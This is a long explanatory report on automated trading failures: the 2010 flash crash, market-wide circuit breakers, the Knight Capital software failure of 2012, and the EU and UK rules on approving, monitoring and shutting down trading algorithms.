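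Even the shares of very large companies ran out of buyers. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, was down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Berman estimates that $25 million of buying at the first price would have prevented the further drop. Anyone who had bought at the low would have made more than 25% within five minutes. Competition would normally bring in a buyer at such a price, but firms could not tell whether the shares were a bargain or the price was a sign that something was wrong.

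### When many firms pause at once

Pausing was often sensible for a single firm, because it could have lost a great deal of money if it kept buying on false prices, and it had no way to check every price by hand. But each firm's pause removes some of the buyers that everyone else relies on.

If ten market makers in one share will each buy 1,000 shares for every cent that the price falls, a sale of 50,000 shares lowers the price by 5 cents. If one market maker pauses, the same sale lowers it by about 5.6 cents. If nine pause, it lowers the price by 50 cents, and a fall that large may trigger the last one's pause. Every firm could test its own pause and find it harmless, because the test would assume that the others were still trading. Regulators now have a similar worry about AI agents that all react to news in the same way.

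Berman compares the afternoon to a stadium where not everyone can see because half the crowd stands and half sits. Everyone could see if they all stood or all sat. The New York Stock Exchange added to the inconsistency by briefly slowing or halting automatic trading in many shares while other exchanges carried on. Traders told the SEC that these halts didn't stop them from trading elsewhere, but some took the halts as another sign of trouble.

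Firms should keep their pauses but make them less abrupt, for instance by having a system offer smaller amounts at lower prices before it stops. They should also leave staff fewer unknowns to resolve. After the crash, regulators banned stub quotes and exchanges set clearer rules on which trades they would cancel. But no firm can arrange for its rivals to pause and restart at the same time, so the exchanges took on that job.

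### Stopping the whole market

The United States already had a circuit breaker, an automatic halt for the whole stock market, but it was not triggered on 6 May. The SEC's chairman at the time, Mary Schapiro (2010), testified that the Dow Jones index was down 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. and lost another 573 points in the next five minutes. That brought the fall to about 9%, but the first halt required 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules did not allow the first halt after 2:30 p.m.

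Within weeks of the crash, exchanges began to pause trading in any large company's shares for a few minutes if the price moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced this with price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent average price and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. They also revised the market-wide halt, which now stops trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close, and again at 13%. These two halts can happen only until 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

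The market-wide halt first operated under these rules in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic triggered it four times in eight trading days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges with advice from large trading firms, found that all of the roughly 9,000 US-listed securities stopped trading promptly. Share quotes became less volatile soon after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended.

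People were still involved in these halts. Exchange staff opened a conference call before each one, and CME's staff stopped futures trading by hand when they heard the announcement. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts traded. CME let those trades stand, while the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts. A trader could therefore still have one half of a hedged trade cancelled while the other half remained binding, as in 2010.

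A common objection to circuit breakers is that they may cause the panic they are meant to prevent. If traders expect a halt when the index has fallen 7%, those who need to sell may rush to do so at 6%, which is known as the magnet effect. The Working Group saw no evidence of it, partly because the index fell further after each halt instead of settling at 7%. This is a weak test, since the magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt. The finding is also unsurprising because the group's members run the system they were assessing.

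Other research is divided. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders held back just before the March 2020 halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought the falls seemed to speed up near the threshold, but warned that it was hard to know what would have happened without a threshold. To avoid relying on four rare halts, researchers whose work MIT Sloan describes used futures data from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from its next halt. They concluded that fear of a halt makes some investors sell aggressively and increases volatility.

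A trading halt can help the market afterwards even if the prospect of a halt does harm beforehand. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that in March 2020 volatility and trading costs rose immediately after the market reopened. But trading volume also rose, and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen most, which did not happen quickly enough in 2010.

The spacing of the thresholds seems to matter too. In January 2016 China introduced a trading pause at 5% and a closure for the day at 7%. The market hit both on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the system. With only two percentage points between the pause and the closure, anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry. Something similar happened in the United States in October 1997, when the market hit the second threshold and closed 24 minutes after reopening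 from the first halt.

South Korea has recently used its circuit breaker far more than the United States has. Trading stops for 20 minutes if the Kospi share index stays at least 8% below its previous close for a minute. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) reports that the halt on 7 July 2026 was the sixth that year and only the 12th ever. The Korean exchange also has a "sidecar", which suspends program trading for five minutes while other orders continue. On 7 July the sidecar suspended program sell orders at 10:23 a.m., but the index kept falling and triggered the full halt at 1:51 p.m.

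More halts followed on 28 and 29 July. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) linked the first to conflict in the Middle East and worries about US interest rates, and The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) linked the second to doubts about spending on AI. A pause can bring back buyers who left because they didn't trust the prices, but it can do much less when investors believe the prices and still want to sell.

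Thailand's exchange tried a longer restriction on automated trading. After an 8% fall halted the market on 4 March 2026, it asked its members to keep program trading switched off until the close, according to the Thai news site MGR Online (2026). That gives people more control over the orders that reach the market, but it removes automated buyers as well as sellers, and the market was short of buyers on 6 May 2010.

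## Knight Capital, 2012: new code for a launch date

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital flooded the stock market with unwanted orders for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Its staff had just installed new software so that customers could use a service that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was launching that day. In the fullest account of the failure, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the SEC blames Knight's lack of certain checks and procedures. Some commentators have blamed a rush to be ready for the launch, but the order gives that view little direct support and does not name haste as a cause.

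### A launch aimed at Knight's business

Knight was one of the wholesalers that fill small investors' orders for retail brokers, and it accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Six weeks before the failure, its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, testified to Congress that its clients included Fidelity, TD Ameritrade, E*Trade and Vanguard (Joyce 2012, *Testimony of Mr. Thomas M. Joyce*).

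NYSE wanted some of these orders. Under its Retail Liquidity Program, trading firms could post hidden bids and offers at least a tenth of a cent per share better than the best public price. The exchange would signal that a better price was available, and brokers could send small investors' orders there to trade at that price. Someone buying 500 shares would save at least 50 cents.

That is a small saving, but the exchange had a lot of business to gain. The order approving the programme, the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE Amex LLC* (2012), cites a review of eight retail brokers that sent almost all their customers' market orders to off-exchange market makers such as Knight. (A market order is an order to trade at once at the best price available.)

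Joyce told Congress that Knight had urged the SEC to study the plan carefully before deciding. But Knight also had to prepare for the plan's approval. Brokers must seek the best terms for their customers, and some commenters asked the SEC whether this duty would oblige brokers to use the programme. NYSE replied that participation was voluntary. Even so, a wholesaler that couldn't reach the new prices might have looked worse to its clients than one that could.

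### Old code on one server

Knight had to change SMARS, its order router, which received parent orders and sent child orders to exchanges. The router still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed from its live servers.

When Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would no longer stop when a parent order was full, but this did no harm while it was switched off.

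Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and its programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that controlled how the router handled an order. A "yes" had once switched on Power Peg and would now mark an order for the NYSE programme. This was safe only if every server had the new code, because the same "yes" would still start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

Staff installed the new code a few servers at a time, starting on Friday 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for releasing code, but Knight had none for the router.

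Releasing software in stages normally lets staff find a fault while its effects are still small, but it probably gave them little chance to do so here, because the flag's new use did not begin until the programme opened. The eighth server could have kept handling ordinary orders correctly all week. To find the mistake beforehand, someone would have had to compare the software on all eight servers or send a flagged test order through each one.

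### An order that never fills

Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, and the router sends child orders for 100 shares each. Ten trades should fill the order:

| Trades completed | Shares bought | Still to buy, with a working counter | Still to buy, according to Power Peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0, so the router stops | 1,000 |
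| 20 | 2,000 | | 1,000 |

Power Peg keeps buying because the amount left to buy never falls. On 1 August it completed an average of about seven trades a second for each affected parent order, with an average size of about 100 shares per trade. At that pace, it fills the customer's order for 1,000 shares in less than two seconds, and after 45 minutes Knight has bought 1.9 million shares.

Another part of Knight's systems detected that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this to the router. The customers got the shares they had asked for, and Knight was left with the rest.

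In all, 212 parent orders set off the fault. The router sent millions of child orders, which led to these totals over the 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds:

| | Total | Average per second |
|---|---|---|
| Trades | 4 million | about 1,500 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | about 147,000 |
| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | about $2.5 million |
| Eventual loss | $460 million | about $170,000 |

According to Joyce's testimony, Knight typically completed about 4 million trades in a whole day.

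Knight had unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others without owning them. It lost about 7% of the value of these trades when it had to undo them. Its own orders had pushed many of the prices against it. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 from a close of $3.50 the night before, according to the Associated Press (2012).

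Some other traders got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. Price changes also triggered the trading pauses for individual shares that exchanges had introduced after the flash crash. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said in a statement reproduced by the law firm CMS (2012) that these pauses and clearer rules on which trades exchanges could cancel had helped to limit the damage.

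### Ninety-seven emails before the opening

Some customers had placed orders to be traded before the market officially opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, these orders caused one of Knight's systems to send automatic emails that mentioned the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of these emails before 9:30. Nobody acted on them or used them to diagnose the fault after trading began.

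Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them, though they look like an obvious warning now. They also mentioned a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier, and its name may have meant nothing to some recipients. Real-time monitoring requires someone whose job is to read a message and decide whether it matters, and Knight had not given anyone that job for these emails, even on a launch day.

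Knight's monitoring of its positions had a different weakness. Senior staff noticed something was wrong when the market opened, because they saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in less than a second at that morning's average pace.

But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, so staff had to check it themselves. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, so they had to know it already to see that the account had exceeded it. The screen also sent no automatic alerts, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy, which was when staff most needed them. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which system was responsible.

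Even a slow automatic limit would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. If the router had traded at its average pace and a limit had stopped it after ten seconds, Knight would have had about $25 million of unwanted shares. A 7% loss on those shares would have been about $1.7 million.

Knight had some automatic controls. Its systems checked orders for errors before they reached the router, but the 212 parent orders were valid and the fault occurred after that check. The router also limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the limit did not apply to orders that, like these, had arrived before the opening to take part in the exchange's opening auction. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have shown far more shares going out than customers had asked for.

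### A repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff had to find the fault while the router was still trading. They had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, a natural step because undoing the latest change is often the quickest way to fix a bad release. But this reactivated Power Peg on those servers while customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes". If the router shared flagged orders evenly among its eight servers, the share that set off the fault rose from one in eight to all.

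The repair would have been safe if staff had also turned off the flag or disconnected the router first. To realize this, they needed to know that the flag had two meanings and that one server was different from the rest. They could have disconnected the router without knowing either fact, which is a good reason to do that before trying to diagnose the fault.

*Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch*, a press report reposted by Infowarrior, reports that NYSE's chief executive said the exchange had contacted Knight within minutes of the opening. It also reports that trading volume reached six times its recent average at 9:58, then fell sharply and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. The late peak would fit a repair that made things worse, but the SEC doesn't say when staff made the change.

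In *Why Knight won't be the only one*, Cendrowski (2012) suggests that market makers find it harder to stop trading than other fast traders do, because they have a duty to stay in the market. That duty may explain why Knight's managers would hesitate to shut down the whole firm. But it is a poor reason for leaving a broken router connected, since Cendrowski also notes that the duty does not apply during a major error.

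The trade publication Advanced Trading quoted David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, who found it "shocking" that the problem had lasted 30 minutes. It also reported an engineer's guess that Knight had taken short cuts and left out a kill switch. One of Knight's trading groups did have an automatic shutdown that stopped certain strategies when they passed set limits on profit and loss, but the router had no equivalent. There was a wider debate, especially in Europe, about whether regulators should require automatic shutdowns.

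### What the SEC found

The SEC (2013) charged Knight with breaking the Market Access Rule. It also found that Knight had broken short-selling rules, because the router sold shares that Knight had neither borrowed nor arranged to borrow. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC's main findings were that Knight lacked effective limits on the router's orders and on the firm's total position. The rule has no specific requirements for releasing software, but it requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. The SEC held that this general duty covered how Knight released code and responded to incidents.

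Knight's own reviews had missed all this. Before the rule took effect in July 2011, compliance staff met with business and technology staff and concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. That kind of review is unlikely to find missing controls, and nobody asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight's written description of its controls also omitted one trading desk until July 2012, although that desk had made erroneous trades in the preceding months.

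An earlier accident could have prompted a broader review. In October 2011, Knight used made-up data for a weekend test of its backup systems. On Monday morning a trading desk was still using the test data to generate real quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system and added a line to a checklist, but it did not ask whether other systems could send orders by mistake.

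The annual certificate was defective too. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but he was required to certify that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. Correct wording would not have stopped the router, but nine people signing misworded statements suggests that the certificate was a weak check.

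The SEC's best-known criticism is that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the failure. Kitchen Soap (2013), an engineering blog, objects to this kind of reasoning because saying what people should have done does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time, and the missing step is obvious only to someone who already knows the outcome. This is a fair warning against blaming the technician or the staff who ignored the emails.

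The technician's mistake is less persuasive as a defence of the firm. People miss files when they copy software by hand, and a firm can plan for that without knowing which file they will miss. The SEC brought its case against Knight, not the technician. Joyce blamed the firm's IT staff, judging by the title of IEEE Spectrum's *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*.

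Another defence, that nobody can test trading software completely, holds for some faults but not for Knight's. Cendrowski quotes an engineering professor who argues that a firm can learn how its program interacts with thousands of others only by using it in the market. Knight's fault did not depend on what other firms' programs did, and retesting Power Peg in 2005 with a single order could have shown that it no longer stopped when it should.

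The trading loss hurt Knight far more than the penalty, which was less than 3% as large. Knight had made $5.4 million before tax in the previous quarter and had $365 million of cash at the end of June. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012) quotes the firm's admission that there was "substantial doubt" about its survival. On 6 August, investors put in $400 million for shares convertible into about 73% of the company. Knight merged with Getco, a trading firm, the following July. Knight's own shareholders bore most of the loss, unlike in the South Korean case, where the exchange covered the broker's losses. Even so, the prospect of such a loss had not led Knight to install the missing checks.

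### How much time Knight had

The argument that Knight rushed its code usually starts from the launch date. The SEC approved the programme on 3 July, and NYSE Euronext, the exchange's owner, announced that it expected to start on 1 August, 29 days after the approval. Computerwoche's *Software Testing Lessons Learned From Knight Capital Fiasco* says that firms had to "scramble to write code", though it wrongly dates the approval to early June.

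However, NYSE had first filed the proposal on 19 October 2011, more than nine months before the launch. After the failure, NYSE officials told Fortune (*In Knight Capital fiasco a flurry of rule changes*, 2012) that the details had been public since that filing and that several firms, including Knight, had successfully tested the system earlier in 2012. NYSE had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, Knight had at least some working code well before the final weeks.

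Firms had less than nine months for final preparations, because NYSE amended the proposal in January and February 2012 and the SEC spent months considering whether to reject it. A firm that finished its code early might have had to change it or throw it away. NYSE also chose a fairly early start. A February SEC notice (2012) described a version of the proposal that allowed the exchange to open the programme up to 90 days after approval, so under that version it could have waited until about 1 October.

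More time to write code would not necessarily have helped, because the new code processed orders correctly on the seven servers that had it. The fault arose because no one copied the code to the eighth server, which probably takes minutes, or checked that it had been copied, which would also have been quick. The reused flag was also part of the 2012 work, but Power Peg had sat unused on the servers since 2003, and its counter had been in the wrong place since 2005.

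The SEC found that Knight didn't require a second check of work on the router, so the technician could have made the same mistake without a deadline. If Knight had normally required a check and managers had waived it to meet the launch date, that would be good evidence of deadline pressure.

The launch date may still have contributed. Programmers short of time might reuse an old flag because creating a new one means changing other systems, and a busy technician is more likely to miss a server. These are plausible guesses, but the SEC does not explain why Knight reused the flag or say how busy the technician was. Knight's rivals apparently had no similar trouble with the launch, according to Fortune, so the shared deadline can't be the whole explanation.

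### What a late start would have cost

Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012), its quarterly report to investors, warned that the programme "could draw market share away from Knight". The consultant Henrico Dolfing (2019) also links the failure to competition among NYSE, Knight and large banks for orders that were moving away from public exchanges.

A few weeks' delay might not have been expensive for Knight, even if its business was under threat. On 9 August the programme traded almost 2.7 million shares, according to Financial Advisor's *Bats plans retail stock program to rival NYSE initiative*. The whole programme's volume that day was less than 0.4% of the roughly 725 million exchange-listed shares Knight had traded daily in the previous quarter.

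Suppose Knight had joined four weeks late and lost business equal to the programme's entire volume for 20 trading days. Assume an average share price of $30. In the previous quarter, Knight's US market making had earned about 0.01% of the value it traded, leaving aside losses from Facebook's troubled stock market debut. The cost of the delay would then be:

2.7 million shares × $30 × 0.01% × 20 days = $162,000

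A delay would have been worth this much if it had removed even a 1 in 2,800 chance of losing $460 million.

Managers in July could not have known how small the programme's early volume would be, and they may have worried more about losing clients than about the programme itself. Knight's US market making brought in about $2.1 million a day. If a broker that supplied 5% of this had moved to a rival because Knight wasn't ready, Knight would have lost about $26 million a year. The SEC mentions no client threatening to leave, but that possibility is a better reason to insist on the launch date than the programme's volume.

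Neither figure explains the missing review, because a second technician could have checked eight servers without delaying anything.

### What managers and commentators blamed

Knight's managers blamed the firm's software, not the deadline. On 2 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) attributed the errors to its own installation of trading software. Joyce said in a television interview the same day that the software had "a fairly major bug" and that the problem had "nothing to do" with NYSE, according to InvestmentNews' *Knight has 'all hands on deck' after $440 million bug*. By September, Joyce described the loss as proof that operational risk was the biggest threat to firms like Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012).

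Knight's silence about haste is weak evidence that there was none, because a firm that expected lawsuits would have found it awkward to admit to a rush. But Joyce had publicly questioned the programme before its approval and could easily have blamed NYSE for launching it too quickly.

Others did blame the exchanges, and Fortune reported one version of the argument. NYSE had already made 35 changes to its trading rules that year, and Nasdaq had made 93. Christopher Nagy, who advised firms on trading systems, said they needed fewer changes to have time to test. On this view, a constant series of deadlines does more harm than any single one, because programmers who are always adapting to new rules have little time to remove unused code.

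That could explain how Power Peg survived on live servers for nine years. Competition would then be a less direct cause, since exchanges were changing their rules partly to win business from one another and from firms like Knight. But nobody has shown that Knight's programmers wanted to remove Power Peg and lacked the time. The number of NYSE rule changes had also fallen from 143 in 2008 to 73 in 2011, and most were minor.

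James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, made the more practical criticism that NYSE had opened the new system to all stocks at once, whereas exchanges usually start with a few test stocks. NYSE replied that it had told firms to use only a few specific stocks at first, which is hard to reconcile with Knight's erroneous trades in 154. If the exchange had accepted flagged orders in only five stocks on the first morning, and Knight had flagged no others, the eighth server would still have malfunctioned, but only in those five.

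## European and British rules on approving, watching and stopping algorithms

Since 3 January 2018, European law has required trading firms to have procedures of the kind Knight lacked for releasing trading software, reviewing changes to it and shutting it down. The rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6 (Regulatory Technical Standard 6). The UK kept them when it left the EU, and the wording in the FCA Handbook is nearly the same. Unlike the US Market Access Rule, RTS 6 has specific requirements for the decision to run a trading program.

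### Approving a new algorithm

Someone chosen by senior management must authorise a firm's automated trading program before it first trades and before any substantial update. The firm must record what it changed in the software, when, who made the change and who approved it. A program that only recommends trades for people to carry out by hand doesn't need this authorisation, because it can't flood an exchange with orders on its own.

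The firm must first test that the program works with each exchange's systems, does nothing unintended and keeps working when markets are under stress. It must do most of this testing on systems separate from those it uses for live trading. The firm can use an exchange's or a supplier's test system, but it remains responsible for the results.

Knight's new code would probably have passed these tests, because the fault was in old code on one live server, and a separate test system might not have contained that old code. RTS 6 also requires a designated person to review any material change to the live systems, which is more relevant to Knight's failure. But the review takes place before the change, and Knight's technician made the mistake while making the change, so a firm could comply with this requirement and still miss a server.

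The next requirement would have helped Knight more. Before releasing an algorithm, a firm must limit how many securities it trades, how many exchanges it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of its positions. The Commission wants these limits to be cautious and staff to watch a newly released program more closely than usual, even if it has already worked well on another exchange. RTS 6 sets no figures. The firm in the example might start with five stocks on one exchange and a maximum position of €50,000, which would limit the damage from most faults before anyone understood them.

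The Prudential Regulation Authority expects more than this from the banks and other firms it supervises. In supervisory statement SS5/18, it asks firms to have code tested by a competent team that did not develop it, and to record any important differences between the test system and the live one. A regional version of an existing algorithm counts as a new algorithm and needs its own tests and approval. These expectations also cover trading in unregulated products, such as currencies for immediate delivery.

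Under SS5/18, each firm should also keep one list of all its algorithms, including recently retired ones, and another of all its risk controls. The second list should show who owns each control, who may change its setting, and whether it stops orders or only sends an alert. Filling in such a list at Knight would have shown that the $2 million account limit neither stopped orders nor sent alerts.

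### When a change needs a new test

Firms change their algorithms constantly, so they need to know which changes count as material. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) defines a material change as one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance with the rules. It suggests that firms consider retesting when they change how an algorithm sets prices, use it in a new market, adjust a kill switch, replace a data supplier or retrain a machine-learning component. The briefing, which ESMA calls non-binding, is mainly for the national regulators that supervise firms.

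ESMA also warns that many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm raises the size of an algorithm's orders by 2% every Monday and retests only after a change of at least 10%. No single change reaches 10%, but after a year the orders are nearly three times as large:

1.02⁵² ≈ 2.8

If the firm compared each version with the last one it had tested, it would have to retest in the fifth week. Without that comparison, small changes can add up to a large untested one even when everyone is acting in good faith and nobody has deliberately split up a large change.

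### Limits on live orders

Once the program is live, every order it sends must pass the firm's pre-trade controls. RTS 6 requires price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and limits on order value, order size and the number of messages the firm sends to an exchange. A broker must run these checks on the orders of clients who trade directly under its identifier, and only the broker may change the settings.

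RTS 6 also requires a limit on how many times a trading strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches the limit, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If Knight had limited each of the 212 parent orders that set off its fault to 100 trades, the router would have stopped trading each order within about 15 seconds at its average pace. It would have traded about 2 million shares instead of 397 million.

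RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, and if the risk management function verifies the order and a designated person authorises it. This is one of the few places where the rules require people to approve a single order.

ESMA says traders shouldn't be able to get past a hard block by obtaining someone else's consent or splitting the order. It recommends adding soft blocks at lower thresholds and making them take a little effort to dismiss, for instance by requiring the trader to retype the order. Several soft blocks in a row should alert the staff who monitor live trading.

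This guidance followed a flash crash in Nordic shares in 2022, which began with a Citigroup trader's mistake. In 2024 ESMA and national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls across the EU. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that practices varied and were "not always robust".

### Who has to watch

Article 16 of RTS 6, *Real-time monitoring*, requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading, including its clients' trading under its identifier, for signs of disorderly trading during the hours it sends orders to exchanges. A firm that trades in several markets or types of product must monitor across them.

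The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it, and so must the risk management function or a separate risk control function that does not report to the trader and can challenge them. An outside company may do the risk function's monitoring. The trader knows best what the algorithm is supposed to do, but may be reluctant to stop one that usually makes money or to admit that it has gone wrong. Risk management staff have less reason to hesitate but may not recognise a problem as quickly.

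ESMA interprets independence fairly strictly. The head of a trading desk isn't independent of its traders. An IT department isn't independent either, because it lacks the powers and procedures to challenge a trader.

The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event that causes it. Alerts must help staff notice unexpected trading by an algorithm and show when one of the firm's algorithms, or a client's direct order, has triggered an exchange's circuit breaker. The firm then needs a process for acting "as soon as possible", which may mean withdrawing from the market in an orderly way.

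The five-second deadline covers only the alert. RTS 6 sets no deadline for the person who receives it, and that person's delay usually matters much more. At the average pace of Knight's router, the damage would grow like this:

| Trading stops after | Trades | Unwanted positions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $12 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $148 million |
| 10 minutes | 890,000 | $1.5 billion |

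Regulators, exchanges, clearing members and clearinghouses must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm must periodically test its contact arrangements, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. RTS 6 also gives compliance staff either direct access to the kill switch or constant contact with the people who have it, which matters because a call from an exchange helps only if it leads to someone who can stop the trading.

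Firms must separately watch for market manipulation, such as orders meant to mislead other traders. This surveillance is easy to confuse with monitoring for malfunctioning algorithms because the same staff and software may do both. But manipulation alerts can arrive the next day, which is too late to stop a malfunctioning algorithm.

### What a kill switch has to do

RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its open orders across the exchanges it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, which lets it cancel a faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest.

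Cancelling open orders is not enough if the program keeps sending new ones. RTS 6 addresses this in its business continuity rules, which require a firm to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and managing the orders and positions left behind. The firm must be able to do this without causing disorder in the market, and must review and test the arrangements every year. The Prudential Regulation Authority defines a kill switch more broadly, to include controls that stop trading or lock a user out.

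SS5/18 is also more specific about who is in charge. A firm should assign an owner to its kill-switch controls and write down what will happen to orders already in the market, what staff should consider before they stop or restart trading, and who has the authority to restart it. The firm should check from time to time how quickly the switch works.

Taking ownership of an algorithm is harder when another company supplies it. ESMA wants contracts to let the trading firm suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent or help, since a kill switch that depended on the supplier would not be effective.

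### The yearly self-assessment

Each year the firm must review its algorithms, its approval process and its compliance with RTS 6. The risk management function writes the report, internal audit checks it if the firm has an audit department, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. ESMA expects firms to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether they comply with each one. This makes a missing control harder to overlook than in a review that starts from the firm's existing controls, as Knight's did.

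The yearly review includes a stress test at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume that the firm handled in the previous six months. If the busiest day of a calm half-year had three times the normal volume, the test covers six times the normal volume, which is less than some firms faced in the flash crash. The test is therefore easier to pass after a quiet period, so a cautious firm would test well beyond the legal minimum.

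### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's August 2025 review covered ten firms of various sizes that traded their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report with the supporting documents, then requested more data and met the firms to examine particular areas. This method is good at finding missing procedures and unclear responsibilities, but less good at showing whether someone would stop an algorithm in time.

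All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and their self-assessments were generally better than those in the FCA's previous review, in 2018. Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm, however small, and some looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. Many firms reviewed an algorithm as if it were new before using it in another market, even if it had worked for years in its original one. After a period of market stress, some firms quickly added the new data to their tests.

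The weaknesses mostly concerned staff knowledge and responsibilities. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge the traders. In some cases, firms had not clearly defined who owned the pre-trade and post-trade controls, or their list of algorithms did not show who was allowed to operate each one. Some firms tested against too narrow a range of market conditions.

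The FCA also found that some firms had small numbers of staff handling large numbers of alerts about possible market abuse. This doesn't show that the firms had too few people watching live trading, but it may be a warning sign, since a firm short of staff to review alerts could easily be short of staff to monitor trading too.

The FCA asked for attestations where it thought them necessary. In an attestation, a firm formally confirms to the regulator that it is meeting a requirement or will do so. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, shows that it asked two of the ten firms for attestations. By September the FCA had sent no further data requests as part of its follow-up, though only a few weeks had passed.

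This review did not cover banks, some of which have since had more serious problems. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* on 3 November 2026 that the FCA had told wholesale banks to strengthen their controls on algorithmic trading. It had found failures that led to unnoticed gaps in monitoring and to unintended positions.

### What people at the firms say

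*Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II* draws on a researcher's 2021 interviews with 19 people, including 13 senior staff at investment firms and three regulators. Firm staff may be franker with a researcher than with their regulator. The interviewees came from the researcher's own professional network, and others declined to take part, so the interviews can reveal problems but can't show how common those problems are.

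Most of the firms had tried to comply and broadly supported the aims of RTS 6. The interviewees couldn't recall a serious incident caused by a poorly approved algorithm. But a senior manager said very few people outside the trading desk and the developers could explain in basic terms what each algorithm did. A compliance officer said colleagues depended on what the programmers told them, which is not an independent check. One interviewee's firm had hired consultants a month before the rules took effect and asked them for the minimum.

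Kill switches varied a lot. Some worked automatically, and others consisted of a chain of people who would step in. One senior manager said the firm had no kill switch as such because it didn't trade its own money. RTS 6 explicitly covers clients' orders, so this is a doubtful excuse for a firm within its scope. The researcher suspected that some firms had never had to use their kill switch, even in a test.

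Several people were unconvinced by real-time monitoring. An employee of a surveillance software company preferred to review trading the next day, when he or she could see what prices did afterwards. One firm's real-time system looked only for sudden bursts of activity, and the manager who described it called it "quite a crude surveillance tool". Much of this scepticism came from people whose job is to catch manipulation, which is easier to spot with hindsight. It has little bearing on runaway programs, for which a crude detector of sudden bursts may be the right tool.

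The interviews include some evidence on competition, though more about cost than speed. One person said brokers cut corners on surveillance because market data is so expensive. Others said firms relied on outside suppliers for systems they could not afford to build. One manager's firm had deliberately slowed some algorithms so that stricter requirements would not apply to them.

### Whether a kill switch should wait for a person

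RTS 6 requires some automatic stops, such as the limit on repeated trades, but it doesn't specify whether a person or a machine should operate the kill switch. Under SS5/18, firms should have both manual and automatic ways to trigger it.

David Lauer, the former high-speed trader who criticised Knight's slow response, argues in WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?* that people cannot monitor such complex systems and that firms need "computers monitoring computers". Knight's unwanted positions grew quickly, which supports his argument.

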